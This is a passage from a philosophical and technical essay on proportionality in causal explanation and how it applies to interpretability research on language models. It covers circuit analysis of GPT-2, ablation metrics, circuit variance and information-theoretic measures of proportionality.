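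The argument so far shows only that the lumped explanation is no better than its rivals. To show that it is worse, Blanchard adds a principle he calls Specificity. Other things being equal, an explanation should not combine a factor that we could have changed to prevent the event with independent factors whose alteration would not have prevented it. Nobody was tickling Sophie, so an intervention to prevent tickling would not have stopped the peck. The principle doesn't favour scarlet over red, because an intervention that makes the target blue rules out every shade of red at once.

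For single events, this is the best reply to the lumped variable. It draws both verdicts from one aim and needs no theory of natural properties. Its weak point is deciding which factors are independent. The red thing in front of Sophie might have been a tile or a shirt, and their colours can vary independently, so even "red target" seems to lump factors together. Blanchard replies that "red target" refers to the particular object Sophie saw. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* objects that his criterion may still count many ordinary causes as disjunctive.

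The objection is more pressing for networks. Suppose a model has several dictionary features for Texas that can be active independently, and any one of them is enough to produce "Austin". The statement "at least one Texas feature was active" then combines independent factors, so under Specificity we should name the feature that was active. Yet the general statement seems to be at the right level, much as "red" is. We could avoid this result by treating the features as different ways of realising a single state, but we would then need a reason to group them.

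In *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, McDonald requires a variable to be exhaustive, meaning that the object must have at least one of the variable's values, and exclusive, meaning that it can have at most one. Both requirements apply only to the possibilities that matter in the context. If scarlet and cyan are the only colours available, "scarlet / cyan" is exhaustive and scarlet is proportional, as it was for List and Menzies when the experimenter owned only two cards. If the target could be any colour, "scarlet / cyan" is not exhaustive, so it is not an eligible alternative to "red / not red".

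Unlike Woodward, McDonald defends proportionality as a necessary condition for causation, so she has to show that ordinary causal claims satisfy it. People say Socrates died because he drank hemlock, although eating it would also have killed him. But he could have done both, so eating and drinking are separate variables. If we hold fixed that he ate no hemlock, whether he drank it determines whether he died. If his jailer could afford hemlock leaves or hemlock milk but not both, eating and drinking would be alternatives, and the proportional cause would be his consuming hemlock.

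McDonald's reply to "scarlet / cyan" succeeds, but exclusivity alone doesn't rule out the lumped variable, because its values, "at least one of these" and "none of these", are exclusive. To rule it out, we have to add that things which can happen together belong in different variables, which is Woodward's distinction again. More usefully, McDonald makes explicit that a variable is proportional only relative to a range of possibilities. Anyone who claims that an explanation of a network is proportional should therefore specify that range.

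### Cohesion

Alternatives that exclude each other can still have little in common. In *Cohesive proportionality*, Rubenstein (2023) imagines that Sophie has learned to peck at both red and green things and pecks at a scarlet tile. The tile's being red seems a perfectly good cause. But "red or green" is more general and also sufficient for pecking, and the rule about independent factors doesn't apply, because a tile can't be red and green all over.

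Rubenstein proposes that a cause must be cohesive and sufficient for its effect, and that nothing more general may be both. Colours form a space in which some are closer together than others, and so do volumes, shapes and many other kinds of property. Roughly, a property is cohesive if it occupies a connected region of its space, meaning one that does not consist of separate pieces. Red is cohesive, but "red or green" covers two separate regions of colour space, and "red or tickled" doesn't belong to any single space.

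This rule selects red whether Sophie has learned one colour or two. It also gives the right answer about Shapiro and Sober's function, because 3 and 22 lie apart on the number line, so we may not merge them, and X's being 3 remains the cause. Cohesion therefore avoids absurd disjunctions and preserves the preference for red over scarlet, which (P*) only partly preserves.

Rubenstein argues that cohesion differs from naturalness, although someone who distrusts natural properties may suspect that they are the same idea. Having both charge and mass is less natural than having charge, but no less cohesive. He adds that scientists already rely on similarity spaces. For example, neuroscientists plot curves of how strongly a neuron responds to different colours. Infinitely many curves fit any finite set of measurements, and we can call one of them simpler than the others only if we know which colours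 lie close together.

It is harder to say which space to use for a network. A polysemantic neuron's activations may fall in a single interval even though the inputs that produce them have nothing in common. "Activation above 2" is then cohesive as a range of activations but not as a description of what the network is responding to. Rubenstein thinks that low-level structure alone is unlikely to settle which properties are cohesive, which suggests that we should go by what the activations represent. But then we have to know what they represent before we can apply the test. The right space is unclear even for the fifty US states, because Texas and Oklahoma are neighbours on a map but may not be neighbours in the model. Cohesion is therefore more useful for criticising a proposed explanation than for finding one.

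(P*) also allows a simpler solution for the pigeon that has learned two colours. We can use a variable with three values, "red", "green" and "any other colour", and say that its value was "red". This variable represents the whole dependence of pecking on colour without merging any colours we would want to keep apart. Clause (b) would have forbidden it, because changing red to green makes no difference to pecking.

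### Irrelevant additions

An explanation can also include an irrelevant condition. Suppose someone says that Sophie pecked because the target was red *and* black holes exist. Black holes exist in every situation we would normally consider, so the combined condition holds exactly when the target is red. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* calls this piggybacking and regards it as a serious problem for definitions that require only that cause and effect vary together, including Woodward's and List and Menzies'. Yablo's definition rules out this explanation, since Sophie would still have pecked at a red target if there had been no black holes.

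Interventionists can give much the same answer. Colour and the existence of black holes are separate variables by Woodward's test, and an intervention on black holes alone would not affect Sophie's pecking. In a network, researchers can actually carry out such interventions, as they did with "Texas", which was decodable at the last word of Gemma's prompt but had little effect.

### Do known weights change the argument?

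Woodward still has to answer the objection that a complete physical explanation is always best because it answers the most questions. Part of his answer is that an explanation has to *exhibit* the dependence in a form we can access, which a derivation that exists only in principle doesn't do. Nobody can derive movements of the stock market from particle physics. Richard Feynman helped create quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and electrons interact, but in the mid-1950s he still said he didn't understand superconductivity. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer later won a Nobel Prize for a theory that exhibits what superconductivity depends on. (P*) compares only explanations that somebody can produce, and in practice these are never the complete physical ones.

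This answer looks weaker for neural networks. Woodward notes that neuroscientists can't calculate a neuron's electrical behaviour from molecular variables alone, because the computation is impossible in practice. A language model's developers know all its weights, as does everyone else if the weights are public, and computing the next token from the input (a forward pass) takes a fraction of a second. We can therefore ask whether a forward pass shows how "Austin" depends on the activations.

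A single forward pass shows that certain activations lead to a certain output, but it does not show dependence, which concerns what would happen if the activations were different. A second run with a changed vector gives only one contrast, as "scarlet / cyan" does. No one could test all the alternatives. Even if each of the 2,560 numbers in Gemma's vector at one token could take only two values, there would be about 10⁷⁷⁰ possible vectors.

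The weights are different because, together with the architecture, they form a rule that covers all those vectors. Woodward counts writing down the governing equations and solving them as a way to exhibit an explanation, and each forward pass solves the network's equations for one case. He also says that a derivation can count as exhibited even if humans can't follow it, so we can't object merely that the calculation is too long to understand. For any particular intervention, we can therefore use the weights and a computer to exhibit what would have happened.

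The weights do not explicitly show which changes to the vector at "Dallas" would leave the model's output as "Austin". Running the model tests only one vector at a time. To answer the question for all vectors, we need a general description of those that lead to "Austin", and "those that encode Texas" is such a description, if it is accurate. A coarse explanation can therefore make explicit a pattern that is only implicit in the weights.

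Woodward's answer holds to this extent, but it is weaker for networks than for physics, where the detailed explanation is not available at all. For a network we have both explanations, and the detailed one is more accurate. Swapping the state in Gemma did not always produce the expected capital, but the full computation correctly predicts the output even in those exceptions. If we ask about a particular intervention, (P*) favours the full computation.

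We therefore need some other reason to call the state variable a better explanation and not just a permissible one. The obvious candidate is economy, which Woodward mentions but doesn't build into (P*). We could restore clause (b) as one consideration among others, so that an explanation is better for each real dependence it captures but worse for each distinction it draws that makes no difference. David Kinney and Tania Lombrozo treat causal descriptions as lossy compression, which offers a way to make this trade-off precise. Shapiro and Sober's example is much less of a problem for such a standard, because merging 3 and 22 saves so little.

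Knowing a network's weights helps less when the behaviour being explained is not the output of a particular token. A forward pass gives a probability for each possible next token, so we can calculate how the probability of "Austin" depends on an activation. But the network's equations don't specify which outputs count as deceiving a user or refusing a dangerous request. Someone has to decide that before researchers can run the model to find out what deception or refusal depends on.

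## Fixing the behaviour to be explained

Suppose Sophie pecks at anything red, but pecks harder at scarlet than at crimson. Red is the proportional cause if we want to explain whether she pecks, but to explain how hard she pecks we have to name the shade. This is why (P*) requires us to fix the effect in advance. Williams and colleagues note that, in philosophical accounts of how scientists discover mechanisms, scientists also start by identifying and characterising the phenomenon.

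For a language model, we have to decide whether to explain one output or a regularity over many prompts, which property of the output to measure, and which prompts to include. These decisions matter a lot in the indirect-object task, which the *MIB* benchmark also uses. In this task, a model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject.

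Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, does this. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, so they were explaining a regularity rather than a single output. Their explanation is a circuit of 26 heads that carries out a simple algorithm: find the names, remove any that occur twice, and output the one left. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before. The S-inhibition heads pass this information to the name mover heads, which then attend less to "John" and copy "Mary" to the output.

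### The property of the output

A model gives every token a score, called a logit. It exponentiates the logits and divides by their sum to get probabilities, so the difference between two logits is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities:

logit(Mary) − logit(John) = ln(P(Mary) / P(John)).

Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 between the indirect object and the subject over 100,000 sentences. On a single prompt, a difference this large would make "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". GPT-2 small preferred the indirect object 99.3% of the time, but gave it an average probability of only 49%. In a separate test, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the model got 79.7% of prompts right. Depending on the measure, the model fails at the task less than 1% of the time or about 20% of the time.

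The figures differ because they measure different effects. The logit difference measures how strongly the model prefers "Mary" to "John". Anything that raises both logits equally leaves it unchanged, including whatever leads the model to expect a name rather than a word such as "the". The probability of "Mary" also depends on whether the model expects a name. A variable that records which name occurs twice may therefore be proportional to the effect "Mary rather than John", but explaining "Mary rather than any other word" requires another variable for whether the model expects a name.

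We could also try to explain the full next-token distribution, meaning the probability of every possible token. In *Proportionality and the Effect-of-Cause Question*, Eberhardt, Fang and Zhang (2024) say that a value of a coarse variable has a *definite effect* if every way of realising that value gives the same probabilities for the effect. "John is the name that occurs twice" almost certainly has no definite effect on the full distribution, because changing "store" to "park" will slightly alter the probability of some token. It may well have a definite effect, or nearly one, on whether the model prefers "Mary" to "John". Choosing to explain the full distribution therefore commits us to very detailed causes.

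At the other extreme, we could record only whether the model gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one. If an ablation lowers the logit difference from 3.56 to 1, "Mary" still has the higher logit, so this measure doesn't change. We would also tend to miss two heads that Wang and colleagues found pushing the model away from the right name, because the answer is already right and removing them leaves it right. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) favours continuous measures such as the logit difference for discovering which parts matter, but accepts accuracy for confirming a hypothesis about them.

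The choice of metric can change which parts of a network look important. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes an experiment that patched MLP outputs at each token to study factual recall in GPT-2 XL. The last token of the subject stood out much more when the researchers measured probability than when they measured logit difference. The ratio used to quantify this was 4.33 for probability and 1.22 for logit difference with one way of corrupting the prompt, and 1.74 and 0.77 with random noise.

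But a change of measure doesn't always matter. *Weight Patching* (2026) studies how models follow instructions, and ranks heads and neurons by two measures, one of similarity inside the model and one of the shift in the whole output distribution. The top 20 heads and top 200 neurons were largely the same on both. Parts with very large effects probably rank high on any reasonable measure, so the choice matters more for the rest.

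### What an ablation leaves in place

To test their circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside it, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences with three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". A name is still a natural continuation of these sentences, but no name occurs twice, so the averages keep the information that a name should come next and remove the information about which name is repeated. With those heads ablated, the circuit achieved 87% of the full model's logit difference.

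Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that the ablation partly determines the task. Replacing the outputs of components outside the circuit with their averages keeps the information that a name should come next, so we only have to explain why the model produced "Mary" and not another name. If we set those outputs to zero instead, we remove that information, and the circuit has to include whatever supplies it. We then also have to explain why the model produced a name at all.

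Miller and colleagues demonstrate this on a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which reports what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections matters only because it carries the position of each character. Positions are the same for every input, so the connection appears irrelevant if we swap in activations from another input. Setting it to zero destroys the positions, so it then appears essential. Even though we know the program, we can't say whether the connection belongs to the circuit until we decide whether finding positions is part of the task. Earlier researchers had concluded that three automatic methods failed to recover the full true circuit. When Miller and colleagues defined the true circuit by the same kind of ablation that the methods used, all three recovered it perfectly.

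Other choices are harder to justify by what we want to explain. Miller and colleagues retested the GPT-2 circuit with a score that is 100% when the circuit and the model have the same logit difference. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. The version that best matched Wang and colleagues' hypothesis had a median well over 100%, so the circuit typically preferred the right name more strongly than the whole model did. Replacing averages with activations from individual prompts lowered the score, as did ablating at every token instead of only the tokens that the circuit left out.

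The circuit's score depends even on the order of the arithmetic. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all the prompts, then divided the circuit's average by the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Dividing the averages gives 3.5/4.1, or 85%. Dividing for each prompt first gives 75% and 500%, which average to about 288%. Dividing first also gave much higher scores on the real circuit.

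Scores for single prompts also vary widely, and Miller and colleagues found a few in the tens of thousands of percent. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that most such extremes are harmless. In their experiments, the worst scores came from prompts where the model had almost no preference, so the denominator of the score was close to zero. The absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts. This accounts for the outliers, but the middle half of Miller and colleagues' scores also spread over as much as 50 percentage points. A circuit that explains the average therefore may not explain why GPT-2 chose "Mary" in one sentence, and anyone who wants to explain that choice should test the circuit on that sentence.

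### Which prompts count

In all of Wang and colleagues' original sentences, the name that occurs twice is also the subject of the last clause. The rules "output the name that occurs once" and "output the name that isn't the subject of the last clause" therefore always give the same answer, just as "red" and "scarlet" pick out the same card if the experimenter has only a scarlet card and a green one. To tell the two rules apart, we need sentences in which both names occur twice.

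Wang and colleagues tried this by inserting a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the part where John gives her something. The model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original sentences. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was only 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. Neither rule describes what the model does when Mary is mentioned again, because the rule about names that occur once gives no answer and the rule about subjects always gives the right one.

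In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the original circuit on similar sentences, with 200 prompts of each type. They then searched for new circuits that would match the model better.

| Mentions of the indirect object | Model's logit difference | Original circuit | Original circuit ÷ model | New circuit |
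|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 | none needed |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 | 1.62 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 | 0.97 |

The original circuit did better than the whole model on prompts where its algorithm should have failed. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation used in the test, which cuts every path into the repetition-detecting heads except the one from the second "John". The circuit therefore can't detect that "Mary" occurs twice, and it always suppresses "John". This problem could not have shown up on the original sentences, because "John" is the only name that occurs twice in them.

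The new circuits contained the same 26 heads and all 110 original connections, plus 10 or 20 connections from the extra mentions of "Mary". Wang and colleagues had therefore found the right heads but described their role too narrowly. The heads respond to repetition of either name, so the model's preference for "Mary" weakens when both names occur twice. The expanded explanation does better under (P*) because it covers more of what the preference depends on, but we can see this only if we count the new prompts as part of the behaviour.

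Prompts can also differ in ways that affect the mechanism but not the answer. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt. In GPT-2 the circuits fell into clusters that depended heavily on which name came first, while in Pythia-160M the clusters depended on smaller differences in wording. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) also uses dictionary features to describe differences between a prompt that begins with Mary and one that begins with John, though its results agreed closely with the earlier circuit of heads.

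Whether an explanation should mention the order of the names depends on the effect being explained. If the model prefers "Mary" to "John" in either order, then order is irrelevant to explaining that preference once we know which name occurs twice. But order is part of any explanation of how information travels through the attention heads. People who disagree about whether GPT-2 has one circuit for this task or several may be explaining different effects.

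### How far circuits vary

Wu and colleagues draw a more pessimistic conclusion from the effects of wording. They traced circuits for 1,000 individual prompts on a task where the model must choose a singular or plural verb. In GPT-2 small, the templates formed two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. The indirect-object task also produced different circuits for different templates. Wu and colleagues argue that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because people can phrase it in unlimited ways. In one case, they took a circuit that encouraged plural verbs on one prompt and patched it on another, where it encouraged singular verbs.

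One proposal is to define a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. This definition could help predict where an intervention will work, but it is a bad way to decide in advance which behaviour to explain. If we count only the prompts that use a circuit as instances of the behaviour, the claim that this circuit explains the behaviour is true by definition. It's better to choose the prompts on other grounds and, if the model handles them in several ways, to report that.

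Some of the variation comes from the methods. Researchers usually compare circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. If two circuits have 100 connections each and share 72, their index is 72/128, or 0.56. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeatedly resampled the prompts and searched again, and got an average index of 0.561 across three models and three tasks. Paraphrasing the prompts gave 0.799. These results look much less worrying than Wu and colleagues', but Méloux and colleagues looked for circuits over whole datasets and did not paraphrase the verb task, where Wu and colleagues found the two separate groups.

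Méloux and colleagues also varied the settings of the search. On the indirect-object task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one circuit had an index of only 0.071 with the median circuit. But every circuit in that comparison disagreed with the full model's output on at least 69% of prompts. Bad explanations can differ from one another even when there aren't several good ones, so this result is better evidence about the search than about the model.

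The choice of search method can affect the circuit found more than the choice of task does. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) applied two automatic methods to six tasks, including this one, in five models. The average index was 0.23 when the two methods searched for the same task's circuit of heads and MLP layers, and 0.56 when one of the methods searched for the circuits of two different tasks.

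Better methods remove some of this noise. Wu and colleagues' method was at least as stable under resampling as the leading alternative, and often more stable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports an average overlap of 0.973 between repeated runs on image classes. Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose a minimum overlap of 0.8, over at least 100 resamples, for calling a circuit stable.

A list of connections may also be too fine a description for the behaviour. *CircuitSteer* (2026) finds a circuit of dictionary features and combines their directions into a vector for steering Gemma-2-2B. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, two samples of examples gave circuits that matched only partly, with an index of 0.58. But the steering vectors were almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97, and reduced sycophancy by nearly the same amount. If the behaviour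 to be explained is this reduction, the vector is closer to proportional than the list of connections, because many of the connections can change with little change in the effect.

### Starting from the cause

In steering experiments, we usually know the cause and want to describe its effects. *CircuitSteer* reports how much sycophancy fell, but a researcher who measures only sycophancy will miss any unexpected change in other behaviour. Medical researchers have to look for side effects in trials for the same reason.

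Eberhardt and colleagues ask how finely we should describe the effects of a given cause. A cause may not be proportional to any of its effects. For example, the food's being scarlet is not proportional to Sophie's pecking, even though it causes her to peck. They therefore propose choosing the most specific effect on which the cause acts definitely. "Sophie pecked the food" is better than "Sophie touched the food" because scarlet food guarantees both and pecking is more specific. This rule mirrors their rule for causes, which favours the coarsest variable whose values all have definite effects.

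A cause that acts definitely on a detailed effect also acts definitely on any coarser version of it, because merging outcomes only adds their probabilities. We can therefore start with a detailed description and merge outcomes until the effect is definite. Unfortunately, this doesn't always lead to a single answer. Eberhardt and colleagues give an example with four possible outcomes and two probability distributions for the same value of the cause. To make it concrete, suppose that we switch on a feature in a chat model at either of two strengths, and sort the responses into four types:

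| Strength | Polite refusal | Curt refusal | Polite help | Curt help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Higher | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

"The feature is on" has no definite effect on the type of response, since all four probabilities depend on the strength. If we merge the types into refusal and help, each has probability 0.5 at both strengths. The same is true if we merge them into polite and curt. No finer description works, because any type left on its own has probability 0.2 at one strength and 0.3 at the other. So there are two best descriptions, and neither is more specific than the other. We can report the rate of refusal and the rate of politeness without giving the strength, but not how often the model refuses politely.

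A definite description can also be more specific than the cause warrants. In another of Eberhardt and colleagues' examples, the cause has three values and the effect again has four:

| Cause | e₁ | e₂ | e₃ | e₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c₂ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| c₃ | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Whenever e₃ and e₄ are possible, e₃ is twice as likely as e₄, so we can't change their relative probability by changing the cause. Eberhardt and colleagues therefore allow a second step, in which we merge outcomes whose probabilities always change by the same factor. Going from c₂ to c₃ divides the probabilities of e₃ and e₄ by three but multiplies that of e₂ by seven, so we merge e₃ with e₄ and keep e₂ separate. If we want a deterministic relation, we can merge e₂ with them too, so that c₁ always produces e₁ and c₂ and c₃ never do.

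This second step gives a sensible description of the neuron that Arora and colleagues rescaled in Llama. Suppose that half our questions have the answer "Austin" and half "Atlanta", and that we get these invented figures:

| Neuron | Austin | Atlanta | Texas | Georgia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Suppressed | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Suppressing the neuron divides the probability of each capital by 4.5 and multiplies that of each state by eight. We should therefore treat the capitals as one outcome and the states as another, and say that the neuron affects whether the model names a capital or a state. The neuron doesn't control which state the model names, so "Suppressing the neuron makes the model say Texas" is misleading, even though it is true of some questions. By contrast, swapping the state variable from Texas to California makes one capital more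 probable and another less, so we have to keep the capitals separate when explaining that effect.

How much the rule simplifies depends on how general our claim is. One exact change to one activation on one prompt produces a single probability distribution, so it has a definite effect on the probability of every token. Under the rule, we must then describe all of these effects, except any that we merge in the second step. The requirement that effects be definite starts to exclude detail when we generalise, for example by claiming that the feature has a certain effect at any strength within a range.

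Probabilities rarely match exactly, so researchers have to choose how large a difference to ignore. They also can't compare every way of classifying long responses, and Eberhardt and colleagues say that carrying out their procedure efficiently remains an open problem. A researcher can still test a few plausible descriptions at several strengths and on varied prompts, and keep the most specific one that holds up.

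## Calculating proportionality on a small network

If a network is small enough for us to test every state, we can calculate which cause is proportional to a chosen effect. In one such network, two neurons, h₁ and h₂, represent four features. Exactly one feature is active at a time, each with probability ¼, and the output is ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Active feature | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ − 1 | Output |
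|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Third | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Fourth | −1 | −1 | −3 | 0 |

The output fires only for the first feature. Both neurons are polysemantic, since each has the value 1 for two features. To explain whether the output fires, we could cite neuron 1, both neurons together, or a variable that records only whether the first feature is active.

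### Grouping states by their effects

Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, give a rule for constructing a cause variable out of finer ones. They wanted to find what it is about an image that causes a behaviour, when the raw data are pixels. Their rule puts two fine states x₁ and x₂ in the same group if and only if

P(E | do(x₁)) = P(E | do(x₂)),

which means that producing either state by intervention gives the same probabilities for every value of the effect E. The groups are then the values of the cause variable. Eberhardt and colleagues adopt this as their account of proportional causes, because it selects the coarsest variable whose values all have definite effects. For a given effect and a given set of fine states, there is only one such variable.

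The network has four fine states. The output fires with probability 1 if we set the neurons to (1, 1), and with probability 0 if we set them to any of the other three states. The rule therefore gives two groups, one where the first feature is active and one where it isn't. The pair of neurons also has definite effects, but it isn't the coarsest variable that does. Neuron 1 doesn't have definite effects, because h₁ = 1 covers both (1, 1), which makes the output fire, and (1, −1), which doesn't.

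The rule uses interventions because observed probabilities can mislead. In an example from Chalupka and colleagues, a horizontal bar in an image makes a behaviour more likely. A hidden factor also makes the behaviour more likely and puts a vertical bar in the image. Both bars predict the behaviour equally well, but drawing a vertical bar into the image does not affect the behaviour. Grouping images by observed probabilities would still separate those with a vertical bar from those without. Chalupka and colleagues prove that, apart from a negligible set of exceptions, grouping by intervention can merge the observed groups but never splits them. Researchers can therefore group states from recorded data first and then intervene on one member of each group.

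*Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* argues that we should prefer the coarsest variable with definite effects because it gives us the most information. If a variable is a cause with definite effects, so is every finer version of it, but the reverse doesn't hold. For example, if the first-feature variable has definite effects, we can infer that the pair of neurons does too, but we can't infer that any of the pair's states can be merged just because the pair has definite effects.

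The result depends on which fine states we start with. The same paper accepts that "red or tickled" is the proportional cause of Sophie's pecking if tickling is among the possibilities, though it holds that the original example leaves tickling out. Similarly, suppose we treat only the two values of neuron 1 as fine states and let the input determine neuron 2. The output then fires with probability ½ when we set neuron 1 to 1 and probability 0 when we set it to −1. These probabilities differ, so neuron 1 is proportional relative to its own two states but not relative to the four states of the pair. Anyone who calls a neuron proportional should therefore specify whether the possibilities included the states of the other neurons in the layer.

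In a network without randomness, the groups always match the values of the effect one-to-one. The rule by itself gives us only "codes that make the output fire" and "codes that don't", which is the trivial division from Franklin-Hall's objection. We learn more when we find that the first group contains exactly the code for the first feature. The rule therefore determines the boundaries of a proportional description, but we still have to find an informative description with those boundaries.

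### Measuring the information

Information theory lets us compare causes that don't meet the rule exactly. The entropy of a variable X measures our average uncertainty about its value in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

Neuron 1 is equally likely to have either value, so its entropy is 1 bit. The pair has four equally likely states and an entropy of 2 bits. The first-feature variable has probabilities ¼ and ¾, so its entropy is 0.811 bits. The output has the same entropy.

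Pocheville, Griffiths and Stotz (2017), in *Comparing Causes*, use this theory to make proportionality and related ideas precise. The central quantity is the mutual information between interventions on the cause C and the effect E:

I(C; E) = Σ q(c) P(e | do(c)) log₂ [P(e | do(c)) / P(e)].

The sum runs over all values of C and E, q(c) is the probability of each intervention, and P(e) is the overall probability of e under those interventions. The result is how much, on average, learning which intervention took place reduces our uncertainty about the effect.

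If neuron 1 was set to −1, the output is off, so no uncertainty remains. If it was set to 1, the output is equally likely to be on or off, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The average uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so neuron 1 carries 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits about the output. The pair and the first-feature variable each leave no uncertainty, so both carry the full 0.811 bits.

Judged by information alone, neuron 1 is therefore worse than the pair and the feature, which tie. For any effect, a coarser description can at best tie with the finest one, because merging states never adds information. The tie fits Woodward's later, permissive condition. To prefer the feature, as his original clause (b) requires, we have to count superfluous distinctions against a cause.

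In *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, Gebharter and Eronen (2023) say that the proposal of Pocheville and colleagues has two goals, to maximise I(C; E) and to minimise H(C | E), our remaining uncertainty about the cause once we know the effect. H(C | E) is 0.689 bits for neuron 1, 1.189 for the pair and 0 for the feature. The feature is now clearly the best of the three, but the goals conflict over the other two causes because the pair carries more information while neuron 1 has less superfluous detail.

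Gebharter and Eronen turn the mutual information into a score between 0 and 1 by dividing it by one of three entropies:

- I / H(E) is the share of our uncertainty about the effect that the cause removes. It is high for causes that give full control over the effect, however much irrelevant detail they include.
- I / H(C) is the share of the cause's own information that bears on the effect. It is high for causes without irrelevant detail, however little of the effect they settle.
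- I / H(C, E) divides by the entropy of cause and effect taken together. It is 1 only when their values match one-to-one, and Gebharter and Eronen use it to measure proportionality.

| Cause of the output | I | H(C) | I / H(E) | I / H(C) | I / H(C, E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0.311 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Both neurons | 0.811 | 2 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| First feature active or not | 0.811 | 0.811 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

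Dividing by the cause's entropy separates the pair from the feature here, but it can fail in other cases. Suppose the effect is which of the four features is active. Neuron 1 then carries 1 of the 2 bits needed to identify the feature. Its own entropy is 1 bit, so its I / H(C) is 1, the maximum, even though it always leaves two features possible. The third measure gives neuron 1 only 0.5 and gives the pair 1.

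We can also write the third measure as

I / H(C, E) = 1 − [H(E | C) + H(C | E)] / H(C, E).

The sum in square brackets is the variation of information. Bourrat had already proposed using it to measure how close the relation between causes and effects is to one-to-one, in *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity*. The first term is large when the cause gives too little information about the effect, which clause (a) of Woodward's original condition forbids. The second is large when the cause includes distinctions that make no difference to the effect, which clause (b) forbids.

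The measure follows the original condition, so Shapiro and Sober's objection also applies to it, but in a mild form. If a cause has ten equally likely values and only two of them share an effect, it scores 0.94 out of 1.

### An effect that suits neuron 1

If we add a second output, ReLU(h₁), it fires for the first or the second feature. Only the codes (1, 1) and (1, −1) make it fire, so the coarsest grouping with definite effects is neuron 1 itself. Neuron 1 carries 1 bit about this output and has an entropy of 1 bit, so it scores 1 on all three measures. The pair's proportionality is 0.5, and that of the first-feature variable is 0.21, the same as neuron 1's for the first output.

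Neuron 1 is just as polysemantic as before, so a polysemantic neuron can be exactly proportional to an effect. This depends on whether the later computation treats all the neuron's features alike. Whether real polysemantic neurons ever meet this condition is an empirical question.

If we want to explain both outputs together, the rule gives three groups: the first feature, the second feature, and the third or fourth. Neuron 1 has a proportionality score of 0.67 and the first-feature variable 0.54, because neither distinguishes all three groups. The pair of neurons scores 0.75, even though it needlessly separates the third feature from the fourth.

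A coarse variable can also be worse than no grouping. If we explain the second output by whether the *fourth* feature is active, the score is 0.21, compared with 0.5 for the pair. Gebharter and Eronen give an example with the same structure and conclude that we can learn only from evidence whether a higher-level cause is more proportional than the states that realise it.

### Which interventions to count

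The information measures depend on how often we perform each intervention, whereas the grouping rule uses only the probabilities that follow each one. So far each code has had probability ¼. Suppose instead that we set the neurons to the codes for the first, second, third and fourth features with probabilities 0.09, 0.01, 0.81 and 0.09. For the first output, the proportionality of neuron 1 rises from 0.21 to 0.76, while that of the pair rises only from 0.41 to 0.47. Neuron 1 now scores higher than the pair because it is misleading only about the second feature, whose code now has a probability of just 0.01. The network hasn't changed, and the first-feature variable still scores 1.

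If we use only the codes (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the pair scores 1 as well. This is the "scarlet / cyan" problem again. *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* avoids it by treating "scarlet / cyan" as a finer version of "red / not red", so that we choose the coarser variable. But we can apply that solution only if we know what effects the untested states would have, and we can't learn that from a score based on two codes.

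We also have to decide what happens to the rest of the network when we set one neuron. Suppose the inputs contain only the first and fourth features, equally often. The two neurons then always agree, so we learn whether the first output fires by observing neuron 1, which gives 1 bit of information. But if we set neuron 1 at random and leave neuron 2 as the input determined it, half of the runs produce the codes (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which none of these inputs would produce. Setting neuron 1 to 1 now makes the output fire only half the time, and the information falls to 0.311 bits. The 1-bit figure overstates the effect of neuron 1 alone because it includes the contribution of neuron 2.

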